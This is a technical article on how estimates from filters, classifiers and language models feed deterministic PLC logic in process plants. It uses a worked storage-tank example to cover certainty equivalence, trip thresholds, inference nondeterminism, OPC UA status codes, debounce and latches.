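# Probabilistic models connected to deterministic controllers in physical plants: how the interface fails and how it is made safe

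## How a plant turns measurements into movement

Industrial process control keeps physical quantities such as level, pressure, temperature and flow where a plant's designers want them. Sensors measure each quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target or a limit, and actuators (valves, motors, breakers) change the process. Most controllers follow fixed rules, so the same reading in the same circumstances always produces the same action. Engineers rely on this when they argue that a plant is safe.

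Plants have also used statistical models for many years, and more recently learned ones. These models include filters that smooth noisy gauges, regressions, image classifiers, neural networks that steer a process, and language models. Each produces an estimate that may be wrong by an amount nobody knows when it is used. A fixed-rule controller acts on that estimate as it would on a known value, often moving the valve before anyone has seen the number. How much harm a wrong estimate can do depends on the machinery between the model and the valve.

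### One turn of the control cycle

One example is a storage tank with a valve on its inlet. The liquid normally stands at 84% of the tank's height. At 90% the plant's logic must shut the inlet valve, and at 100% the tank overflows. While the tank fills, the level rises by 0.5 percentage points a minute, so it takes 12 minutes to rise from 84% to 90% and another 20 to reach 100%. The valve takes one minute to close, during which the level rises by at most another 0.5 points.

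A level transmitter turns the height of the liquid in a tank into an electrical signal. On the common 4-to-20-milliamp circuit, an empty tank gives 4 milliamps, a full tank gives 20, and a tank at 84% gives 17.44. An input card converts that current into an integer in the memory of a programmable logic controller (PLC). A PLC is an industrial computer that reads inputs, runs fixed logic and sets outputs in a repeating cycle.

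Engineers call one pass of the cycle a scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper about software that proves properties of PLC programs, describes the steps. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once, as a snapshot of the plant. It then runs the user's program from top to bottom, taking inputs only from the snapshot, and copies the results to the output cards. Finally, it handles network messages, runs diagnostics and resets a watchdog timer that confirms a healthy scan. The cycle typically repeats every 1 to 100 milliseconds.

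The snapshot is more a convention than a rule. Under IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC languages, a periodic task runs the program, but the standard does not define how a scan reads inputs and writes outputs. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) points this out and adopts the order that two open-source implementations use. Different makes of controller may therefore handle a number differently when a model sends it over a network in the middle of a scan.

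The program compares the level with a setpoint and with a limit. The setpoint, here 84, is the value at which the controller is meant to hold the level. The program computes the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, then adjusts the valve in proportion to the gap, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. This is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. The comparison with the limit, here 90, produces a single bit showing whether the level has reached it.

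The bit leaves through an output card and drives a relay. Typically, the relay cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, the solenoid vents the compressed air that was holding the inlet valve open, and a spring pushes the inlet valve shut. The advantage of this design is that a power cut also closes the valve. Some equipment needs power to reach its safe state, so a power cut can be lethal. *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, a paper by the safety consultant Foord, cites the 2009 accident at Russia's Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station, where the floodgates needed electricity to close. When the power failed, the gates stayed open and 75 people drowned.

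A PLC is a deterministic controller, so the same inputs and internal state always give the same outputs. This makes it possible to prove mathematically how its program will behave. The tool that Dantas and colleagues built lets every input take any value at every scan, then proves that a stated condition, such as two valves never being open together, always holds. Such a proof can show that the logic is right, but not that the integer in memory matches the liquid level in the tank.

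### Layers of protection

Sensible designers use several layers of protection to keep liquid in a tank, rather than relying on a single control loop. Each layer is meant to work when the one before it has failed.

Normal control handles nearly everything, and the alarm backs it up by calling for a person to act. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the alarm function as including the sensor, the annunciator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to respond. HSE's *Control systems* gives the chance that an operator fails to take the right action as about one in ten for a well-designed system, and one in a hundred at best where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The operator also needs enough time. According to Foord, the nuclear industry allows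 at least thirty minutes for an operator's response, but an alarm on the example tank would leave less than twelve minutes before the level reached 90.

If the operator does not act, a trip automatically moves the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the tank, it shuts the inlet valve at 90%. An interlock forbids or forces an action while some condition holds. For instance, it blocks a command to open the inlet while a maintenance hatch is open. According to HSE, an interlock clears by itself once the condition passes, whereas a trip should stay tripped until someone resets it, unless the designers can justify otherwise.

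In plants with serious hazards, the trip usually belongs to a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators separate from normal control, whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that act on the physical world) that the two systems are separate because a failure of normal control should not damage the safety function. Historically, they shared no wiring or network. Some newer products let them exchange data or put both in one device, which reduces the equipment needed but leaves engineers with more to prove about the systems' independence.

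The outermost layer is physical. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a bund, the wall around a tank, catches spills. A bund works without measurements, so an error in a level estimate cannot disable it.

Layers of protection multiply safety only if they fail independently. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, neither the high-level alarm nor the trip worked on the night in December 2005 when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The alarm depended on a level gauge that staff had long known was faulty. The trip was independent and set above the alarm, but its switch had recently been replaced with a new design. According to Foord, nobody on site realised that the new switch would move to its test position unless someone locked it correctly.

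A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a safety function must be. Safety integrity is the probability that the function does its job when needed, under all stated conditions and in the stated time. IEC 61508 defines four levels, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Engineers set the level by estimating how often the hazard would arise, how bad it would be, and how much of the risk the other layers already remove. Each occasion when the plant needs the function is called a demand. Where demands are rare, engineers measure the function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

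A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Makers advertise SILs for single components, but HSE warns that the level must still be confirmed for the complete function, and that the result depends heavily on how often the function is tested. For software, the standard instead prescribes development methods for each level, and these do not suit a component whose behaviour comes from its training data well.

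### Four kinds of model

Four sorts of model can feed this chain, and they are uncertain in different ways.

A state filter keeps a running estimate of a quantity, such as the level in a tank, and of that estimate's likely error. At each step it predicts the new level from the previous one and the known flows, takes a gauge reading, and averages the two, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. The accuracy of its error estimate depends on the accuracy of its assumptions about the flows and the gauge.

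A soft sensor infers a quantity from measurements of other quantities. For the tank, it could calculate the level from the total flow in and out, without a level gauge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, published in *The Chemical Engineer*, the engineer Brian Neve argues for this kind of cross-check. His example is the Texas City refinery, where a distillation tower overfilled in March 2005 and the explosion killed 15 workers. He argues that a model tracking mass balances could have exposed the gap between the level indicators and the real inventory. That is plausible, but it is a judgement in hindsight and no one has tested it. A small constant error in a flow meter also accumulates in a mass balance, so the inferred level can look smooth while it drifts away from the true one.

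A classifier assigns its input to one of several categories and usually gives each category a score. It might take a camera image of the tank's surface and return "liquid" or "foam", or take a vibration signal and return "normal" or "worn bearing". The score looks like a probability, but whether it can be used as one depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its scores match how often it is right.

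A sampled generator, such as a language model, builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so the same question can yield different answers. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used an agent built on a language model to set the power of two heaters on a real laboratory rig. The agent had to hold the average temperature at a target while disturbances affected the two sides unequally. With a simulator and a validator checking its proposals, it performed about as well as PID control. They also found that it sometimes failed to follow instructions and approximated the physics crudely. To make its behaviour repeatable, they chose settings that nearly eliminate random sampling.

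Those settings show that a system can be repeatable without being correct. A neural network with frozen weights can return the same output for the same input every time, just like a PLC, and still be wrong in one case out of fifty. Turning off a language model's sampling makes its mistakes reproducible but doesn't remove them. Neve's article contrasts probabilistic AI with process control, which "must be deterministic". That contrast is common in the trade, but it conflates repeatability with correctness.

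### How much a model may do

The same estimate can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the plant lets it move. It has the least authority when it only advises a person, as in Honeywell's control-room assistant, which uses language models. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant gave its predictions an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm would have sounded, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). Emerson (2026), another maker of control systems, announced agents for power and water plants in July and said that operators always keep command. Both accounts come from the makers themselves. In either case, a person would have to accept a wrong estimate before anything moved.

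A model may instead change a setpoint, the target that the ordinary controller works toward. The controller still runs the valve, and its limits still apply. Plants have long layered targets this way. In the systems that NIST describes, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to controllers in the field. Moving from advice to setpoints can take little engineering work. At two Evonik sites, in Germany and Belgium, models recommend operating conditions and operators review them before making any change. In one process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the model, though this before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the company is now developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would apply the same numbers without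 operator review.

A model that commands an actuator goes further, because its output is the valve position or heater power itself. The laboratory heaters are one example. Siemens also sells a way to do this, in which models on a computer beside the machine exchange data with its PLCs in real time. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* lists motion control among the uses.

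The most serious authority a model can have is deciding when to trip the plant. If it misses a real high level, the tank keeps filling towards its rim. If it trips without cause, the plant loses production, and after enough false trips someone will be tempted to bypass it. Neve rules out probabilistic guesses for safety shutdowns, interlocks and PID loops. Industry has followed this rule more strictly for shutdowns and interlocks than for PID loops. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, learned agents already control a gas-treatment unit at the Saudi plant through its control system, while the safety and interlock functions remain unchanged.

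Where a model sits in the plant's computer hierarchy usually limits its authority. Engineers describe that hierarchy with the Purdue model, which numbers the levels from the equipment upwards. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. The last column below matches these examples to the four kinds of model. It places the filter and the soft sensor based on the data they need, not on the agencies' list.

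| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples from CISA | Kind of model usually there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training | State filter inside an instrument |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing | State filter, classifier |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory control | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | Soft sensor, classifier |
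| 3 | Site-wide production systems and data archives | Maintenance prediction, advice to operators | Soft sensor, classifier |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow, analysis of exported data | Language models and agents |

CISA typically places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Its table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is not a record of what plants actually run. Honeywell's assistant, released four months after the guidance, already runs language models below those levels, as part of the control-system network at about level 2. The language-model agents that Emerson (2026) announced in December fit the table better, because they support process simulation and refinery planning, which inform decisions but do not move valves. A generative model can also affect the lowest levels without supplying live values. Rockwell Automation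 (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code. Once engineers load such code, it runs deterministically, like any other PLC code, and any errors in it run too.

### The tank with a model in the loop

Now suppose a model replaces the transmitter and writes an estimate of the tank's level into the PLC's memory once a second. The error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 2 points of the true level and about 95% within 4. In the simplest version, the tank has no separate level switch, and the PLC compares the estimate with 90% to decide whether to trip. The PLC reads each estimate between ten and a thousand times before the next one arrives. Even when the tank is filling, its level rises by less than a hundredth of a point in that second, so any visible jump between estimates is error.

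Suppose the model reports 88. The tank may well be at 86 or 90, and 91 would not be surprising. The PLC leaves the inlet open because 88 is below the threshold of 90. It would do the same with an 88 from a gauge accurate to a tenth of a point.

Every instrument has some error, so plants leave a margin below the limit. This works when the error is small, stable and known in advance, because engineers can choose the margin once and write it into the logic. A model's error can change. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components have significant error rates and perform worse in conditions their training data covered poorly. It concludes that these components must supply calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty, and that the system around them must hedge against that uncertainty or act to reduce it.

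A conventional control loop has no way to use such a statement. The usual logic holds one value in one register, and comparing it with 90 returns true or false. The PLC could easily store a standard deviation beside the level, but that number would change nothing until someone wrote a rule for how the valve should respond to it.

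## How a probability distribution becomes a single number

A filter that estimates the tank's level assigns a probability to each level the tank might be at, given the data. These probabilities form the posterior distribution. Somewhere between the filter and the PLC, a line of code has to replace this distribution with a point estimate, a single value such as the average, so the PLC gets no information about how likely the other levels are.

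### Two filters

In a Kalman filter, the estimate's likely error takes the form of a variance, the square of the standard deviation. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example small enough to work by hand, and its variances carry over to the tank. The filter starts with a variance of 1. Nobody knows the flows exactly, so predicting one step ahead adds another 1, which makes 2. A gauge reading then arrives with an error variance of 1. Suppose the filter predicted a level of 84 and the gauge reads 87:

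- gain = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3
- new estimate = 84 + 2/3 × (87 − 84) = 86
- new variance = (1 − 2/3) × 2 = 2/3

The gain is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction. With a noisier gauge (variance 5), the gain drops to 2/7 and the estimate moves only to 84.9.

The filter's variance formula does not include the gauge reading. If the gauge had read 97 instead of 87, the estimate would have risen to 92.7 but the reported variance would have been the same, even though the filter's own assumptions make a 13-point gap between prediction and reading practically impossible. Because a broken gauge does not increase the reported variance, engineers often monitor this gap separately.

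A Kalman filter always describes the level with a single bell curve, for which the average is a fair summary. A particle filter can represent other shapes by using a large number of guesses, called particles, each of which is one possible level.

Suppose the tank was 70% full when a network fault hid the state of the inlet for fifty minutes. The level is still 70% if the inlet was shut, but 95% if it was open, because the tank fills at half a percentage point a minute. A particle filter with 1,000 particles would handle this in four steps.

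1. **Predict.** The filter moves each particle according to the flows it might have experienced, plus a little random disturbance. If an open and a shut inlet are equally likely, about 500 particles stay near 70 and 500 end up near 95.
2. **Weight.** A rough measurement arrives, perhaps from a thermometer on the tank wall. Each particle's weight is the probability of that measurement if the particle's level were the true one. Say this is 0.3 for the particles near 70 and 0.2 for those near 95. The two groups then weigh 150 and 100 in total, or 60% and 40%.
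3. **Resample.** The filter draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which leaves about 600 near 70 and 400 near 95. Poor guesses die out, and the computing effort goes to the plausible ones.
4. **Summarise.** The software averages the particles: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 95 = 80.

No particle is near 80. The filter also loses information before the averaging step, because 1,000 particles cannot represent very rare events. A level with a probability of one in ten thousand will usually have no particle, so the filter will estimate its probability as zero.

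### Controlling as if the estimate were true

The PLC now receives 80, which is four points below the setpoint, so the level loop opens the inlet further. The value is also ten points below the trip limit, so nothing trips. Yet there is a 40% chance that the level passed the limit some time ago and that the tank is ten minutes from overflowing.

The median and the most probable value do no better, since both are about 70. Sending the standard deviation along with the mean still leaves room for a large error. The standard deviation here is the square root of 0.6 × 10² + 0.4 × 15², or about 12 points. An engineer who assumed a bell curve with that spread would put the chance of a level above 90 at 21%, roughly half the true figure.

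Certainty equivalence is control theorists' term for acting on an estimate as if it were the truth. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines it in two steps. The designer first works out the best action for every state of the plant, as though the state were visible. The controller then applies that rule to the estimate. A PLC that reads a model's output from a register and compares it with 90 is doing the second step, even if nobody considered the first.

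The practice is optimal when the state changes linearly with its previous value and with the control action, the cost function grows with the square of the deviation from target, and the noise is Gaussian. These are the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) conditions. Even then, the optimality has to be proved. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that using the estimate with the smallest error does not automatically minimize the cost function.

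The proof depends on how squared costs behave. If the level has mean m, the expected squared distance from the setpoint is

E[(level − 84)²] = (m − 84)² + variance.

The controller can change only the first term. A control action moves the true level and the filter's prediction by the same known amount, so it cancels out of the error and leaves the second term unchanged. Uncertainty therefore adds the same penalty for every action and does not affect which action is best.

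The two humps in the tank's distribution do not by themselves rule out certainty equivalence. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) cites an older theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, under which certainty equivalence holds even with non-linear measurements, as long as the control does not affect how accurate the estimates are. If squared distance from 84 were all that mattered, treating the level as 80 would be correct. But the tank's cost function isn't quadratic, because being 16 points too low loses some production, while being 16 points too high spills the contents. An estimate of 80 may therefore be adequate for the level loop but useless for the trip.

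Certainty equivalence can also fail when an action changes the quality of later measurements, which control theorists call a dual effect. In Corva's example, the sensor gets noisier as the system moves away from zero. The noise variance is 1 if the system stays at zero and 5 if it moves two units away, where the next reading carries about a third as much information. A tank could behave similarly if fast filling churned the surface and disturbed the gauge. Slowing the inlet would then allow more time and make the next reading more precise, but a certainty-equivalent controller does not account for the added precision. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* gives a worked case in which the link between sensor and controller has the same effect because it rounds readings coarsely. The rounding in a PLC's input card is usually too fine for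 this to matter much.

Physical limits, such as a valve's maximum opening, also cause problems. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) examines a closely related practice, planning as if future disturbances will take their average values. Under these limits, this is optimal when the controller plans one step ahead, but for longer plans the proof covers only some states of the system.

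Bozkurt and colleagues briefly mention the most telling failure for the tank. A certainty-equivalent controller will never pay for a measurement that reveals the true state, because it already treats the state as known. Most operators faced with a 60–40 split between 70 and 95 would send someone to look at the tank.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much worse certainty equivalence can be than the optimal policy. The bound shrinks with the expected distance between the estimate and the truth, so a good estimator makes certainty equivalence nearly optimal. It requires the costs and the dynamics to be smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar costs and similar futures. The bound doesn't help here because the expected distance between 80 and the true level is large, at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points, and the cost is not smooth, since a spill makes it jump at the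 rim.

### Where to put the cut-off

A trip requires a yes-or-no decision rather than an average, and classifiers are built to make such decisions. The software compares the classifier's score, usually between 0 and 1, with a cut-off and sends only the result to the controller.

*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes such a classifier, built for a remotely operated machine that buries power cables in the seabed. An arm on the machine pushes the cable down. If the force gets too high, the arm retracts, which can leave the cable too shallow and require an expensive second pass. The classifier fits in 32 kilobytes and warns of harmful force peaks up to three minutes ahead, which is about how long the arm takes to reach soil that the tools at the front have already met. The warning is intended for an operator or an automated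 controller.

On recordings from two wind-farm projects, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.84, meaning that it scores a random moment before a peak higher than a random quiet moment 84% of the time. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks moments, but it doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more peaks but also slows the machine more often when no peak is coming.

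The costs settle the question. Let p be the probability of danger, C_false the cost of acting when there was none, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there was. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If an overflow costs 99 times as much as a false trip, the tank should trip whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. The particle filter's estimate is 40%, so tripping is right as long as an overflow costs more than one and a half times as much as a false trip, as it clearly would for a tank of petrol.

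The same formula changes the decision for the simpler model from the first section, whose error has a standard deviation of 2 points. When that model reports 88 and there is no other information about the level, the chance that the tank is at 90 or above is 16%. The PLC leaves the inlet open, but a 1% cut-off would trip the plant at any estimate above 85.3. That is so close to the setpoint of 84 that ordinary scatter in the estimates would keep tripping a healthy plant, so the model is too imprecise to use both for holding the tank at 84 and for enforcing a limit at 90.

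The formula needs a calibrated probability, and many classifiers' scores are not calibrated. It also treats the decision as final, whereas the PLC decides again on the next scan. A tank that has just reached 90 still has twenty minutes before it overflows, so a short wait for better data may do less harm than either error. A fixed cut-off implies a ratio of costs even if nobody writes it down, so engineers who object to putting a price on an injury or a death do not avoid the comparison by using one. A cut-off of 50%, a common default in software, treats a missed trip and a false one as equally bad.

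### Numbers from a language model

A language model produces a setpoint the same way it produces a sentence, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for a customer-service agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

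| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token. To sample, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.70 falls just past the segment for looking up the order, so the agent escalates the case even though looking up the order was three times as likely. The software then adds the chosen token to the input for the next one.

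In a plant, that one token could be a digit, turning a setpoint of 84 into 94. The probabilities are also unsuitable for a controller, because a probability of 90% on the digit 8 measures how strongly the preceding text favours that digit, which may have little to do with the actual liquid level. The software usually keeps the text and discards the probabilities anyway.

Setting the temperature to zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest score. On many servers, the same input can still give different outputs, even though this rule involves no random choice.

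The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, a compact number format that language models often use, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 comes to about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first. If 1.0 and 0.0016 are added first, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.0. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these three numbers to illustrate the problem.

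A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the batch size. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason that language-model services give varying answers. The load on a server varies unpredictably, and the batch size varies with it (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025). The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

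The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the answers that change between runs are mostly those the model was already unsure of. Yuan and colleagues show one such case, in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the same pattern across several models and processors, with negligible numerical variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

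When one token changes, all the text after it can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small model one at a time, then again in batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds far more finely, removed nearly all the variation.

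Server software can also force a fixed order of additions, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own server. Gond and colleagues measured a worse case on the same software, in which one request that needed repeatable output more than halved the speed of all eleven requests in the batch. The fix also holds for only one type of processor, because moving to a different processor design can change the results again, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

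A plant can avoid all this more easily than a public service can. It can run the model on its own computer, one request at a time, and keep the hardware and software unchanged. The lost throughput hardly matters when the model serves only one controller. A plant that rents its model over the internet has these options only if the supplier offers them.

### What industrial signals convey about quality

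Plants have long had ways to mark a bad measurement. On a 4-to-20-milliamp circuit, the level of the current can signal a fault, under a recommendation called NE 43 from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. In the 2003 edition, according to *NAMUR basic information* from the control hardware maker Beckhoff, currents between 3.8 and 20.5 milliamps carry a measurement, while 3.6 or below and 21 or above signal a fault. A cut wire gives zero current, so it registers as a fault. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) lists the main changes since then as a safety margin for detecting the signals and rules for how a device behaves while it starts up.

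The particle filter's estimate of 80% would leave an output card as 16.8 milliamps, well inside the valid band. NE 43 lets a transmitter signal its own failure with a current outside that band, but a model that averages two incompatible possibilities hasn't failed in that sense. A model that writes directly to the PLC's memory has no output current, so it can't signal a failure this way.

Digital links offer more detail. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, attaches a 32-bit status code to each value. Two of the bits give the severity, which is good, uncertain or bad. OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires the receiving software to check the code before using a value, never to use a bad value, and to use an uncertain one "with care". Other bits can give a reason. The reasons listed in OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* include reduced sensor accuracy,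 a simulated value, a value entered by hand, and a value derived from fewer good sources than required.

None of these codes can express a quantity, so "Uncertain" is the same whether the error is half a point or twenty. A model whose output is always somewhat uncertain could set the flag on every value, but the PLC's programmer would then have to ignore the flag or stop using the model. A plant also cannot add a code meaning "outside the model's training data" on its own, because the standard forbids servers to define their own codes.

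OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server that does not support status information to return "good". So "good" can mean either that a device checked itself and found no fault or that nothing was checked. The code describes the conditions under which the software produced the value. Even a server that supports status information would therefore probably report the estimate of 80 as "good", since its inputs arrived, its program ran and the result fell within range.

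### What the message should contain

A sound message from a model to a controller would contain at least five pieces of information. OPC UA can transmit structured values, so the communication link is rarely the obstacle to sending such a message.

| Field | On the tank | What the controller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 80% | Run the ordinary level loop |
| Interval | 70% to 95% | Compare the upper end with the trip limit |
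| Timestamp | Time of the newest measurement used | Reject an estimate that is too old |
| Validity domain | Liquids, flows and levels covered by testing | Reject an estimate made outside them |
| Model version | Release number, plus hardware for a language model | Refuse a version that nobody has approved |

The timestamp has to record when the plant was measured, not when the model wrote its answer. If the model's input freezes while its program keeps running, the program can keep sending a tank level of 84 with a new timestamp every second. After ten minutes of filling, the actual level would be five points higher. OPC UA leaves the receiver to check whether a value is stale, and its code for a last usable value does not mean that the value is stale.

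The validity domain is likely to be narrowest when the tank is nearly full, which is when accurate estimates matter most. A well-run plant trips at 90%, so its records contain few levels above 90% for a model to learn from. The model's estimates above that level are extrapolations, and the message should mark them as such.

The PLC needs no new logic to use the interval. If the cost calculation sets the trip at a 1% chance of danger, the model can send the level that it gives only a 1% chance of being exceeded. The PLC can compare that number with 90 exactly as it does now, and the comparison will then account for the model's uncertainty. This upper bound is about 95 for the two-humped distribution and 92.7 for the simpler model reporting 88, so the inlet closes in both cases. The level loop can go on using the average. This works only if the true level exceeds the bound no more often than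 the model predicts, which takes separate methods to establish.

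## What the controller does with a wrong or noisy value

A controller that receives only the value applies its fixed rules to that value, including any error in it. Some rules make a brief error harmless, while others prolong its effect, so the damage depends on the control program as well as the size of the error. The simpler of the tank's two models is enough to work out these effects. It writes one estimate per second, with an error standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

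### Repeated threshold tests

At the normal level of 84%, the trip limit of 90% is three standard deviations away. A normally distributed error is that large, in the upward direction, with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 readings. But the model produces 3,600 estimates an hour. If their errors are independent, the probability that none of them reaches 90 is

(1 − 0.00135)^3600 ≈ 0.008,

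so a false trip within the hour has a probability of about 99%. On average, the first one comes after 12 minutes.

The usual remedy is debounce, in which the PLC acts only when several readings in a row have crossed the limit. The probability that three particular readings all cross it is 0.00135³, or about 2.5 in a billion. An hour contains 3,598 runs of three consecutive readings, so the probability of a false trip in an hour falls to about 9 in a million, or roughly one false trip in thirteen years.

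On the tank, waiting for three crossings in a row does almost no harm. When the true level is exactly 90, half the readings fall below the limit, so the wait averages 14 seconds. The liquid rises by about a tenth of a point in that time.

The program has to count new estimates, though, not scans. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan time reads each estimate a hundred times. If the filter counts three scans, a single bad estimate passes it within 30 milliseconds, and the chance of a false trip in an hour is back to 99%.

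The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one second to the next, but a model's errors often aren't. In the Kalman filter worked out earlier, a third of the old error passes into each new estimate. Foam on the surface or glare on a camera can distort an image classifier's output for minutes.

Suppose the model's error stays constant for a minute at a time, then changes to a new random value. An hour then contains 60 independent errors instead of 3,600, and the chance that at least one of them takes the estimate past 90 is 7.8%. Each crossing lasts 60 readings, so the three-reading filter stops none of them. The risk of a false trip is almost 9,000 times the 9 in a million that the engineer calculated. A longer wait would help, but the engineer can choose its length only after measuring how long the model's errors last.

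A constant error can make the filter miss a real overflow. If the model's readings are 15 points low, they scatter around 85 as the tank overflows. That is five points below the limit of 90, so three readings in a row almost never reach it.

When a model reads this low, tripping on a single reading is safer than using the three-reading filter. The valve takes a minute to close, so a trip must start before the true level passes 99.5%. If the noise is independent, then as the tank fills from 84% to 99.5%, the single-reading rule has about a 19% chance of tripping because one estimate is far too high. With the three-reading filter, the chance is less than one in a million, because debounce removes isolated high readings even when they would have caused a needed trip.

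### Latches

A latch is a bit of memory that stays set after the condition that set it has gone. Trips normally have one because, without it, noisy readings just above and below the 90% limit would make the inlet valve start to close and reopen every few seconds.

The latch also gives a momentary error a lasting effect. At a true level of 84%, the single-reading rule produces about five false crossings an hour. Without a latch, each would send a one-second close command, which would barely move a valve that takes a minute to close. With a latch, the first false crossing shuts the inlet until someone resets the trip.

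Engineers can use two limits instead, so that the inlet closes at 90 and reopens only when the level falls below, say, 87. The gap between the limits has to be wide compared with the noise. Three points is too narrow for this model because it is only one and a half standard deviations of the model's error, so ordinary scatter would keep opening and closing the inlet.

Latches can also exclude a faulty source of data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), a report on an Airbus A330 accident, describes how the aircraft's flight computers compare three sources of each measurement. If one source differs from the middle value by more than a set amount for long enough, the computers ignore the relevant part of the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight, without warning the crew. A fault that comes and goes quickly doesn't last long enough to set this latch.

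### Wind-up, wear and hunting

The loop that holds the level at its setpoint responds to every estimate, including those far from any limit. Its integral term, the accumulated gap between the setpoint and the estimate, can prolong an error after the readings have recovered. Suppose the estimate sticks at 80 for ten minutes, starting when the true level is 84. The four-point gap accumulates to 40 point-minutes, and the inlet keeps opening further. If the inlet opens fully at the start, the true level reaches 89.

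The estimate then returns to the correct value of 89. The gap is now minus five points, but the accumulated total still pushes the controller towards filling, and at that gap it takes eight minutes to return to zero. The inlet may stay open for part of that time, even though the estimate is now correct. How long it stays open depends on the weights the engineers gave the proportional and integral terms.

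Engineers call this integral wind-up. It also happens with perfect measurements, when the valve reaches the end of its travel and the controller keeps accumulating the gap with no effect on the flow. The standard fix is to stop the accumulation while the valve is at its limit or the reading has a bad status, but a plausible but wrong 80 from a model has no such status.

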